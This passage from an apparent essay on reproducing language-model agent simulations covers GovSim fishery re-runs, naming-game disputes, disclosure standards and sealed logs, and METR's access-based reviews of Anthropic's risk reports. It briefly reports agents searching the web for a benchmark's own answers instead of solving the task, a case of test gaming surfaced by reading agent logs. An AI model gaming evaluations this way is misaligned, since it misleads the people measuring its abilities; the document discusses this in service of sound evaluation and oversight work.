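Some of the catches reported in the repeat are impossible. If five agents empty a 100-ton lake in one month, they catch an average of 20 tons each, as the original reported. The repeat reports averages of 27 to 33 tons for four models whose runs lasted one month. For Llama-2-7B, the average of 30 tons and standard deviation of 17.3 would fit two runs at 20 tons per agent and one at 50, but in that third run the five agents would have caught 250 tons from a lake that held 100. Perhaps the software sometimes counted what the agents asked for instead of what they caught, which a log of requests and catches would confirm or rule out.

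The two papers also seem to calculate over-usage differently. Piatti and colleagues define it as the share of decisions that exceed the sustainable catch. With five agents and one month, that share can only be a multiple of 20%, yet they report 21.43%, or three fourteenths, for Llama-3-8B in every run. The repeat's figure for the same model is 86.7%. A reader who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the agents exceeded the sustainable catch four times as often in the repeat.

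Two models with the same name can also differ. The original team ran a compressed version of Llama-3-70B, which stores the weights with less precision, while Curvo and colleagues ran Meta's own version. This difference might explain why Llama-3-70B survived a month longer in the later run, though Llama-3-8B also survived a month longer, and both teams list the same file for that model.

GPT-4o's average catch was almost identical in the two studies, but its standard deviation across runs fell from 7.7 tons to 0.6. Piatti and colleagues used five seeds, while the reproduction's fixed settings include a single seed, 42. If all three of its runs used that seed, they were probably more alike than runs with different seeds would have been.

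The universalization prompt had the reported effect in both studies, though the size of the effect differed. Llama-3-8B survived in one of five original runs and all three repeats, while GPT-3.5 survived in three of five original runs and every repeat. With so few runs, chance could explain both differences (p = 0.14 for Llama-3-8B).

It is unclear how many times Curvo and colleagues ran each set-up. They report three runs, but the caption to these results refers to a "single-run approach". The average over-usage for Llama-2-13B is 70%, but three one-month runs contain 15 decisions, and 70% of 15 is 10.5, which is not a whole number. Two runs would fit, because 70% of 10 decisions is 7. The original table also has a labelling problem. Its universalization results include a model called GPT-4, but the improvements listed for it match only GPT-4-turbo's earlier scores.

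None of this overturns the main result, because a community that lasts 12 months is easy to distinguish from one that collapses in the first or second month. Supporting a claim about exactly how much the agents catch, or how often they overfish, would require the logs from both studies.

### Taking out the trash

Curvo and colleagues also changed the game. In one new version, the agents share a house and have to remove trash before it piles up. The mathematics is meant to be the same as in the fishery, but of the 11 models tested in both versions, 8 always survived in the trash version and 3 always survived in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

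A simpler possible explanation than loss aversion is that the model tends to name a high number when asked for an amount, which would make it overfish but also remove plenty of trash. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run and survived every trash run, which fits both explanations equally well. A researcher could separate them by asking the agents how much fish or trash to leave instead of how much to take.

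Another test mixed strong and weak models in the same group. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the weaker agent caught 20 tons in the first month. It agreed to a limit when another agent asked about its catch, then reduced its catch to 10 tons. All of these groups survived. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can teach weak ones to cooperate.

The comparison lacks a control, because groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake before their first conversation. They might also have agreed on a limit if they had been able to talk. Strong models did not always keep a mixed group going. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average, while groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents always lasted 12. In the mixed town in Emergence World, it is also hard to tell which agents influenced which.

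The effect of translating the instructions into Japanese depends heavily on how success is defined. Curvo and colleagues report no significant change in behaviour, but GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12, which counts as a failure under the original rule. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, but each agent caught about 86 tons instead of 119.

### Newer models and the number in the prompt

van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original GovSim results "to a large degree", including the finding that larger models did better. They then tested models trained to reason at length before answering, and these did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

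*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) supports only part of the original study. It confirms that GovSim is useful for studying cooperation and that the universalization prompt helps, but it finds that some recent small models also sustain the resource. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3-70B, which failed in 2024. The original team was right about most of the models it tested, but size was a poor predictor of how later models performed.

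Silverio's team also looked into why the universalization prompt works. In the fishery, it tells agents that the fish population will shrink if everyone catches more than a stated amount, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. An agent can follow this without any moral reasoning by catching 10 tons. The team compared several kinds of prompt, and those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the number. Van Erven and colleagues similarly found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better without them.

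The prompt helped in all three reproductions, so a fourth group that repeated the experiment would probably find the same effect. But it would not learn whether the agents were considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Testing that required a prompt with only the number or only the principle.

Later work also suggests that small models have caught up. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a modified fishery on eight newer models, including small ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano. When fish were plentiful and agents could not make laws, at least one agent remained after 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs. This survival rate is not directly comparable with the original's, because each agent in the modified version needs seven units of fish per round and drops out if its catch and savings fall short.

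Rehm's main addition lets agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. With plenty of fish, everyone who remained in the community avoided starvation in 30 of 40 runs with laws and 21 of 40 without. The p-value is 0.035 but rises to 0.21 after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so the benefit of self-government is a good candidate for an independent repeat. However, Rehm recommends a different environment for future studies because GovSim takes so much computing power.

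### Eighteen software studies that looked complete

GovSim had working code, dated model names and original authors who answered questions. Many studies lack at least one of these. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers on language models from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Most gave a model separate tasks, such as translating or summarising code, rather than running agent simulations.

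Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of those 18 could be run. Two reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce.

The problems with the 18 promising papers were mostly ordinary ones, and several papers had more than one:

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting software versions | 6 |
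| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors during a run | 2 |
| A retired outside service | 1 |

Of these problems, only model retirement is specific to commercial language models. Agent experiments have all the same problems and usually involve more code, because they also need a harness, a simulated world and stored memories.

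Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figure fell within the middle 95% of their results. In one study, GPT-4 had translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly. In 15 repeats, it translated about 46% to 55% correctly. The original paper did not give the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that choice.

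Angermeir and colleagues' test is easier to pass when results vary a lot. In a study on finding security flaws, one configuration's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 repeats. The published 75.2% fell within that range, but so would almost any figure a researcher might have published, and Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about calling this a reproduction. In a study on reading computer logs, results barely varied between repeats, and some published figures failed the test even though they were within about one percentage point of the repeated results.

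GPT-4-turbo's catch in the fishery would also fail, because the original average of 108.8 tons per agent falls outside the range of the three repeats, which all gave exactly 120. Curvo and colleagues instead tested whether the community lasts 12 months, and the same runs pass that test. Fishery experiments therefore did better than software studies partly because the claim being tested was less precise.

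Curvo and colleagues asked the original authors for help and got working files, while Angermeir and colleagues contacted none because they wanted to know whether the published material was enough. More of the 18 studies might have run if Angermeir's team had requested the missing files. But authors move on and lose old code, so a study that depends on their help becomes harder to repeat over time.

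Some papers at the conference had a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery, which meant that reviewers had judged their code reusable. About a year later, half of these papers had code that was incomplete, broken or too poorly documented to use.

### An agreement with several explanations

The naming game is a standard way to study how groups form conventions without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play it in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, the program pairs agents at random, and both choose a name from the same list, such as F or J. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent sees its own past rounds but nothing about the rest of the group, and its prompt mentions only one partner.

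The groups still settled on one shared name. The study also reported a collective bias, meaning that groups chose some names more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference. A small minority that always used a different name could get the whole group to switch.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first came from reading the public code. After two agents match, the program cuts each agent's list of names to the one that matched, which makes later matches on that name more likely whatever the language model does.

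Their second objection is that the models' training data may have included such games. Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognised the rules, prompting each model ten times. Most models identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer could predict how the game would end. An agent could therefore be reproducing patterns of coordination from its training data, and its choices would look the same as those of an agent developing a convention with others.

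Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli responded in August 2025 with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defended the shortened lists as a standard part of the naming game, which they had chosen so they could compare models with people and with earlier theory. They also checked the answers Barrie and Törnberg had published and found that most models described a two-player game. When they asked each model directly, five times, every answer described a two-player game.

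Repeating the first successful name works for two agents but not for a larger group. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on F while agents 3 and 4 agree on J. If all four keep using those names, agents 1 and 3 will never match. Some agents have to abandon a successful name before the group can agree, so the agents must be doing something beyond the strategy they describe when asked.

The reply is convincing on this point, but it doesn't dispose of both objections equally well. The findings fit the two rival explanations to different degrees:

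| Finding | Could the shortened lists explain it? | Could knowledge of such games explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The group settles on one name | Yes, simple programs that follow this rule also settle on one | Only if agents also adapt to new partners |
| Some names win more often | No, the rule treats all names alike | Not easily, since nothing in the theory favours F over J |
| A stubborn minority changes the group's name | Probably, because simple rule-following models predict it | Perhaps, if agents see that switching pays after several mismatches |
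| Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents drop an agreed name without any such minority | No | No |

Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the shortened lists cannot account for the minority's success. But they also write that this result matches theoretical models, whose agents follow simple rules. Their best evidence is the last finding, together with the differences in preferred names between models. Even so, the preference might arise inside each agent once it has a history to read, rather than from the group. A researcher could test this by showing a single agent two histories that are identical except that F and J are swapped. If the agent favours F in both, the group is only amplifying a preference that its members already have.

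Barrie and Törnberg did not report running the groups again. More runs would not have helped them, because even if a thousand more groups all settled on one name, every explanation in the table's first row would still be possible. Telling the explanations apart requires changing the experiment, for example by leaving the lists at full length or by running the same code with simple programs in place of language models. Barrie and Törnberg would prefer a new game that no model can have read about, though they admit it is hard to invent one that is also worth studying.

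Each team could test the other's argument because the material was public. The critics found the rule in the original code, and the original team found the two-player assumption in the critics' data.

A team led by Garcia raised a similar doubt about a different game, in which agents with different interests negotiate a deal. When the team repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, one agent working alone did about as well as the group in many scenarios. The agents' scores therefore don't show that negotiation was necessary, even if every score can be reproduced.

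### Checking longer runs

Checking an explanation this way is much more expensive for a simulated town that runs for days, and outsiders may not have the software. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt Emergence World with a different engine, altered rules and shorter runs, so theirs is a replication under changed conditions. If their town has fewer thefts than the original, any of these differences could be the reason, so the lower count would not show that the original count was wrong.

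They learned more about the original world from its logs, although four of its 20 relationship types remain unidentified.

Projects such as AI Village and *Agents of Chaos* are harder still to repeat. Their agents use real or virtual computers over long periods, and AI Village's agents also use the live internet, so no one can return to the same starting point. Re-analysis suits these projects better, because an outsider could compare an agent's report that it sent an email or finished a task with the messages and files it left behind, if the project kept both.

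| Case | Type of check | What was available | Result | Reason for any failure or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim fishery, original models | Re-run, with three runs per set-up | Public code after repairs, prompts and the same dated commercial models | The same models survived and collapsed, but several finer figures differ | Few runs, different ways of counting and no test of the models with mixed results |
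| GovSim, newer models and prompts | Replication under changed conditions | The public game | Some small models now succeed, and the number in the prompt explains most of its benefit | The claim about size did not extend to later models |
| Software-engineering studies (not agent simulations) | Re-run, up to 30 times | 18 apparently complete sets of code and data, of which five could be run | None reproduced fully, two in part, three not at all | Missing files, unspecified versions, faulty code and retired models |
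| Conventions in groups of models | Review of the code and new questions to the models | Public code, prompts and answers | Nobody disputes that the groups agree on a name, but the cause is contested | Several explanations predict the same outcome |
| Emergence World | Re-analysis of logs, and replication under changed conditions | Prompts and tool-call logs, without the engine | 16 of 20 relationship types identified, but the original totals not tested by a like-for-like re-run | The engine is private, and the rebuilt town had different rules and shorter runs |

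## What to disclose, archive and share

Barrie and Törnberg could question the naming game because its code was public, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues could study Emergence World's relationships because its logs were public too. No existing standard would have required either original team to release everything needed to check its work. How much a team should release depends on what it claims. The usual reasons for keeping a log private seldom justify withholding all of it, and teams can let outsiders test any parts that stay private.

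### What the existing standards require

Since 2006, researchers who build simulations without language models have had a common format for describing them, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). Grimm, Railsback and colleagues published the current version in 2020. A description has seven parts: the purpose, the entities and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting state, any outside data, and the detailed rules for each process (the submodels). For the village, the order of turns would go in the third part and a live weather feed in the sixth.

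The seventh part is hard to write for simulations that use language models. In an older simulation, a villager's rule might be "take two meals if hungry, otherwise one", and a reader could program it from the description. A villager that runs on a language model has no such rule. Its designers can name the model and print the prompt, but readers can't use that description once the provider retires the model. The protocol also covers only how a simulation works, so a team can follow it fully without publishing a log of what happened.

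Baltes and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines for software-engineering research that uses language models. They ask for the model's exact version and settings, the software around it, the prompts and the logs of interactions, and they recommend including an open model for comparison. The guidelines cover much of what the ODD protocol lacks, but they are only advisory and were not designed for a shared world that runs for days.

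NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. In the 2025 version, authors state whether they report error bars, release code and describe their settings. They also disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the experiments they report, which could reveal unreported runs. They may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason. The checklist has no separate question about logs.

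The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stronger legal backing, because the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models rigorously and reproducibly. They send detailed reports to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The reports include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample can be a whole trajectory, meaning a complete record of what an agent did, or a single response.

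Five single responses would be of little use for a long run. A random draw of five from the 8,168 actions by Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town would have about a 0.2% chance of including any of Kade's three violations. The Code also requires companies to supply any trajectory that matters to their understanding of a risk, but the company decides which ones matter. The Code applies only to companies that develop models, so a university group or a firm like Emergence AI can run a simulated town without duties under it.

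| Standard | What it requires | Who enforces it | What it omits for a multi-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD protocol | A seven-part description of the simulation | Nobody centrally, though some journals encourage it | Logs, model changes, operator actions |
| Social Simulation Audit Card | A claim, planned variations and a verdict | Nobody | Logs, storage, model changes during the run |
| Guidelines by Baltes and colleagues | Model version, settings, software, prompts, logs | Nobody centrally | Restartable copies of the world, operator actions |
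| NeurIPS checklist | Answers about code, settings, error bars and computing | The conference | Any duty to release logs |
| Badges of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Files that reviewers judge available or reusable | Each conference's reviewers | Any later check that the files still work |
| EU Code of Practice | Rigorous evaluations, with sample outputs | The AI Office | Studies by anyone who does not develop the model, and public logs |

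### The Social Simulation Audit Card

The card by Ye and colleagues is the only one of these designed for groups of language-model agents. It has five steps. For the village, they might look like this:

1. State the claim, its purpose and what has to stay the same: "the store runs out before day 12".
2. List the choices to vary and decide whether each is part of the subject. The number of villagers is, but the choice between a paragraph and a bulleted list is not.
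3. Before looking at any results, fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion, for example an empty store in at least eight of ten runs.
4. Report how much each change affected the result, and how uncertain that estimate is.
5. Give a verdict that covers only the conditions tested.

| Verdict | What it would mean for the village |
|---|---|
| Robust | The store runs out under every variation the team tried |
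| Scope-limited | It runs out with ten villagers but not with five |
| Implementation-sensitive | It runs out when the instructions are a paragraph but not when they are a list |
| Inconclusive | The team did too few runs to tell |

Choosing between the two middle verdicts depends on the second step, which is a matter of judgement. Ye and colleagues class the number of posts each agent sees in their simulated social network as an implementation detail, but real platforms also choose how many posts to show, so another researcher could reasonably call it part of the subject. A finding that changed with the number of posts would then count as limited in scope rather than dependent on an arbitrary setting. Deciding the classification in advance at least stops a researcher from choosing the more favourable verdict afterwards. The card's developers acknowledge that they did not do this for their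 own two case studies.

They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that a change had no effect. If letting agents recall ten memories instead of five makes no visible difference in three villages, the result is inconclusive, because a sample of three could easily miss an effect.

A completed card would show which variations the team tried, but readers need logs to check whether the team counted correctly. Ye and colleagues kept the full prompt and raw response for every decision and recorded whether the parser could read the response. However, their card does not require other teams to keep these records.

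### How often researchers comply

Few researchers shared the code for their agent-based models even before language models. Janssen (2017) checked 2,367 articles published between 1990 and 2014 and found that about 10% made their code available.

The 85 software-engineering papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined did better on code but left out many basic details. They predate the guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, so they show what researchers did without that advice.

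| What the 85 papers provided | Papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 77 |
| Prompts or prompt templates | 50 |
| Code and data that were not hopelessly incomplete | 35 |
| Temperature | 29 |
| How they handled the limit on prompt length | 22 |
| Other sampling settings | 14 |

The ACM's badges did not guarantee that a paper's files were complete or still available. The lowest badge, for available files, requires a plan for permanent access to data but doesn't mention code or require the files to be complete. Of the three papers with only that badge, one had a repository that had since expired and another had incomplete files. Half of the papers with the badge for reusable files no longer qualified for it. The ACM leaves the review process to each conference, and nobody rechecks the files afterward.

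Angermeir and colleagues also found no sign that studies with a badge or an exact model version were easier to reproduce. Only five studies ran at all, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a completed checklist as evidence that a result will hold up. The best test of a package is for someone outside the team to try to run it before publication.

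### Reasons for withholding a log

Researchers have good reason to edit a log if it contains personal data about real people, for example because agents sent emails or talked to users. This reason doesn't apply if all the people in the log are fictional. Researchers can often replace each person's name with a consistent pseudonym, so that readers can still follow who did what. This is not always enough, because a job title and a town may identify someone without a name.

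Published logs should never contain credentials. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used to buy model calls, and they spent a substantial amount of its credit (METR, 2026). A key is a short string that a program can find and remove, and it stops working once its owner cancels it. If agents discovered a weakness in somebody's software, the researchers should withhold the details until the owner has fixed it. Neither a key nor a software weakness is a reason to withhold the rest of the log, or to withhold it forever.

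Publishing a log that contains the answers to a test others will reuse can contaminate the test, because future models may learn the answers in training and appear more capable than they are. A village has no answer key, but a future model trained on 15 days of Emergence World logs might recognise the town and act as the earlier agents did. Barrie and Törnberg raised the same concern about the naming game. Researchers can reduce the risk by encrypting the log and publishing the password next to it, which keeps out programs that collect training data automatically but still lets people read the log.

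Trade secrets are harder to handle because the secret part may determine the result. A company can reasonably refuse to publish its simulation engine. But if the engine treated replies it couldn't read as thefts, outsiders with only the finished tool-call log could mistake a software fault for crime by the agents. Such a company can still report what happened in its simulated town, but readers have less reason to believe its explanation of why it happened.

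Providers' terms are usually not a good reason to withhold logs. They generally allow customers to publish a model's outputs, though they commonly forbid using them to train competing models, which limits how others may use a published log. Copyright is a bigger obstacle, because agents that read the web fill their logs with copied articles. The public version can give each page's address, the time it was read and a hash, while a private copy keeps the text. Angermeir and colleagues avoided redistributing unlicensed research code by writing software that downloads each study's files from the original source and then applies the necessary changes. This works only while the original source is online.

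### Removing a field without breaking the hashes

If researchers hash a log during the run and later delete a name from it, the hashes no longer match. They can avoid this by hashing each field separately:

    hash of field = H(random value, contents of field)
    hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n-1, all field hashes in entry n)

To remove a field from the public log, the researchers replace its contents and random value with the field's hash. Readers can still recompute every entry's hash and compare the last one with the hash deposited during the run. They can therefore see which fields are missing and confirm that nobody altered the others. A reviewer with access to the private copy of the log can check that the removed text is the original.

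Without the random value, a reader could guess the removed field by hashing "one meal", "two meals" and "three meals" and seeing which result matched. The researchers have to plan all this before the run starts.

Researchers should also list what they removed, why, and which findings depend on it. If the team removed 200 passages from the village's log and 190 of them came from the two days before the vote on rationing, a reader should know that before accepting the team's account of the vote.

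### Evidence that only the reviewer could see

A company can also let an outside reviewer read the private material and publish a judgement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies had also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

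METR used its access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This was not an agent experiment, but readers of a private agent log would be in METR's position. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

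METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which goes further than some of its earlier reviews. In February, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report. A similar table would be useful for a redacted agent log, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

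Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not automatically justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private.

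The argument also applies to agent logs. A company that doesn't want competitors to see its logs can still show them to people who don't work for a competitor. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a parliamentary committee may lack the technical staff to judge the logs.

Someone who relies on the November assessment has to trust that Anthropic gave METR genuine and sufficiently complete data, and that METR interpreted it well. Some evidence suggests that METR is independent. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already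 have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, a reviewer who needs a company's permission for the next assessment risks losing it by being too critical.

Interpretation is the bigger problem. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but readers cannot check because the evidence is redacted. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement.

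For agent experiments, this suggests that a single trusted reviewer is enough when a question has one right answer that any competent person could find in the log, such as whether 120 meals left the store by day 6. Other questions are open to interpretation, such as whether the villagers developed a norm against greed. For these, at least two groups should read the log independently, and the public version should include as many of the relevant messages as possible.

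Better access can also come with more redaction, so an unredacted review is not necessarily the better-informed one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different part of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers worked only from the internal risk report, without the wider access that METR received later.

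Even small redactions can make an evaluation harder to check. In a comment on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what the public version omitted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that the redactions did not affect the conclusions. That may well be true, but a reader with only a short extract cannot tell whether the next paragraph changed its meaning.

### Arrangements between public and private

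A team that cannot publish its whole log has at least four other options, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted public log with a full sealed copy | Recompute whatever the public part allows, and ask for a check of the rest | The team, for a fair choice of redactions, and whoever holds the sealed copy |
| Access for vetted reviewers | Read everything, but publish only part of it | The reviewers, and the people who chose them and supplied the data |
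| Delayed release | Check everything, but only after a set date | The team, to keep its promise, unless someone else already holds the files |
| Queries on a private log | Send in code and receive totals | The holder, to run the code on the complete and genuine log |

Queries work well in medicine. OpenSAFELY, a British platform, lets researchers analyse millions of patients' records without seeing any of them. They write their code using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. The platform also publishes the code. A company could offer the same for an agent log, so that outsiders could test, for example, Akkil's claim that hugs spread from agent to agent in Emergence World.

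The main weakness of queries is that people find only what they think to look for. Nobody would query for duplicate withdrawals unless they already suspected the bug. A holder could reduce this problem by also releasing the complete log for a few days, chosen at random after the run. Queries can also reveal private facts, such as when someone asks how many agents emailed a certain person on day 8 and the answer is one. OpenSAFELY deals with this by withholding very small counts.

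Delayed release suits information that is sensitive only for a time, such as an unpatched software flaw. The release date matters. Emergence AI's tool-call data, for example, appeared long after most of the press coverage. If an archive already holds the files and opens them automatically on a fixed date, readers don't have to trust the team to release them.

Some evaluators publish their agents' full records without much difficulty. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs on nine tests, at a total cost of about $40,000. The team released the records, about 2.5 billion tokens, encrypted to protect the tests. Reading them revealed behaviour that was not visible in the scores, such as agents searching the web for the test itself instead of solving the task. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, have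 also required teams to submit their agents' records with their scores.

These runs are much shorter than a 15-day simulation, but their combined records are about three times as long as the earlier estimate for a 15-day town.

Outside researchers can check open-weight models without any arrangement with the developer. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which it wrote without the developer's involvement. All three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download.

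### A minimum package for each kind of claim

No single standard includes every item in the table below. The last column shows which standard each item comes from or marks it as an addition.

| Item | "It happened once" | "This model tends to do it" | "This mechanism causes it" | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The complete run, or a redacted log with a sealed copy and a list of removals | Every run, including failed ones | Every run in every condition | Logs: Baltes and colleagues. Sealed copy, list of removals and failed runs: additions |
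| Code and starting state | The exact version used | The same, tested by someone outside the team | The same, with a setting that switches the supposed cause on and off | Starting state: ODD. Usable code: ACM badges. Outside test and switch: additions |
| Model record | Names requested and returned, provider, dates and settings | The same, with regular test prompts if the model is hosted | The same, with all conditions run side by side | Version and settings: Baltes and colleagues. Test prompts and side-by-side runs: additions |
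| Number of runs | One | At least five if all agree, more if they do not | At least four per condition, and usually many more | Reporting uncertainty: NeurIPS checklist. Numbers: the calculations given earlier |
| Robustness tests | None | At least one rewording of the instructions | Alternatives for the choices closest to the cause, a control condition, and several model families if the claim is general | Audit Card. Control condition: addition |
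| Plan | How the team chose the run | Number of runs and main outcome, fixed in advance | The same, with the result that would count against the claim | Audit Card. Choice of run: addition |
| Storage | Ten years with a permanent identifier | The same | The same | Ten years: EU Code. Identifier: addition |

A claim about a single event requires little supporting material, but the log must be complete because it is the only evidence. For a claim about a tendency, a gap in one of 20 logs matters less than knowing that there were 20 runs and not 40. A claim about a cause requires the most material because the team has to rule out other explanations as well as luck.

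Some claims need more than these minimums. Ye and colleagues say researchers should show that a simulation's result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model, even if the simulation only suggests an idea. "Our village suggests that AI agents may be greedy" needs that test despite the "may", whereas "The store ran out on day 6" doesn't, because it only reports what happened in one run.

### The package applied to an invented study

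Suppose a team wants to publish a paper called "Rationing notices stop AI agents from exhausting shared resources". The team ran the village five times without a notice, and the store ran out before day 12 every time. It then ran the village five times with a notice, and the store lasted in four of those runs. All the runs used one snapshot of a hosted model. The team also tried the notice twice with the instructions written as a list, and the store ran out both times.

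The team can publish complete logs because the villagers are invented and nobody searched the web. Each log is sufficient evidence for claims about what happened in its village.

The store ran out in all five runs without a notice. This also supports the claim that it usually runs out without one, on this model and with these instructions. The lower bound on the probability is 55%. The team didn't test another wording without the notice, so it doesn't have the evidence needed for a broader claim about the model.

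The title makes a causal claim on thin evidence, so the verdict on the Audit Card would be "inconclusive". Four out of five against none out of five gives a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The two failures with the list might mean that the notice works only in one format, but they could also be bad luck, since comparing them with the five villages that got the paragraph gives a p-value of 0.14.

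The study also had no control condition. Any official-looking notice, even one about the weather, might make the agents more careful. The team could test this by running villages with a weather notice of the same length. It should also plan a new set of villages with the list and repeat the main comparison on a second model family. Until then, a more accurate title would be "A rationing notice and food stores in ten simulated villages", and the abstract could report the two failures with the list.

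### Where to keep the record, and who pays

Files are safer in a public archive with permanent identifiers than on a team's own website or code page, where the team can delete or move them. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, is free and gives each deposit a DOI, an identifier that still leads to the deposit if its web address changes. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, gives each version of a program an identifier computed from its contents, so readers can check that the code hasn't changed.

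Zenodo normally allows 50 GB per deposit, enough for ten of the 15-day runs estimated earlier if the team stores repeated text and unchanged files only once. If the team stores every copy, the ten runs would take 250 GB. Storing that for ten years would cost about $600 at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, at most a third of the earlier estimate for the runs' model fees. An open model's weights may be too large to include, but the deposit should at least include their checksum.

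Ten years is a reasonable minimum for keeping logs. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code agree to keep their documentation for at least that long, and many universities have a similar rule for research data. Most hosted models become unavailable long before then, so the log may be the only part of the experiment that still exists when someone doubts a result.

A sealed copy costs more than a public one because someone has to answer requests, check who is asking and supervise access. If each request takes two days of staff time at $400 a day, one request costs more than ten years of storage. The holder also has to keep intruders out. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it described the incident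 as a near miss.

The team that ran the experiment should not be the only holder of the sealed copy. Students graduate, companies close, and an owner can refuse access when a request becomes awkward. A university library or data archive could hold the copy under an agreement, signed before the run, that sets out who may see it and who decides on requests. Funders could pay for this as part of the grant. A company that wants outsiders to believe its results should pay the archive in advance, so that the archive does not depend on the company's goodwill later.

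### The cost to small laboratories

Heavy requirements could favour rich laboratories, because a doctoral student could not afford 30 runs on four models for every study. Small groups have done much of the useful checking so far, and a rule requiring more runs might have stopped Curvo and colleagues from repeating the fishery experiment.

Most of the cost comes from the number of runs. Recording the model's name, keeping the prompts and publishing the log costs little, so expense is not a good reason to skip any of these steps. Ye and colleagues would make the other requirements depend on the claim, and the minimum package does the same. A student with one 15-day run can publish a detailed account of it. A company with one run per model can do the same, but should not conclude from those runs that one model is safer than another, however much they cost.

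Scaling could still benefit companies if they can cite trade secrets while universities have to publish everything. A journal or conference could require both to make claims only as strong as the evidence that readers, or reviewers the team did not choose, were able to check. A company could still keep its evidence secret, but doing so would limit what it could publish there as an established finding.

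Scaling the required package to the strength of the claim also gives researchers a reason to word a strong claim weakly. The caveats in the Emergence World paper did little to change the headlines, and a team could write "may" in its conclusion but claim a cause in its title and press release. Reviewers should therefore request the package that matches the strongest version of the claim in the title, abstract or publicity.
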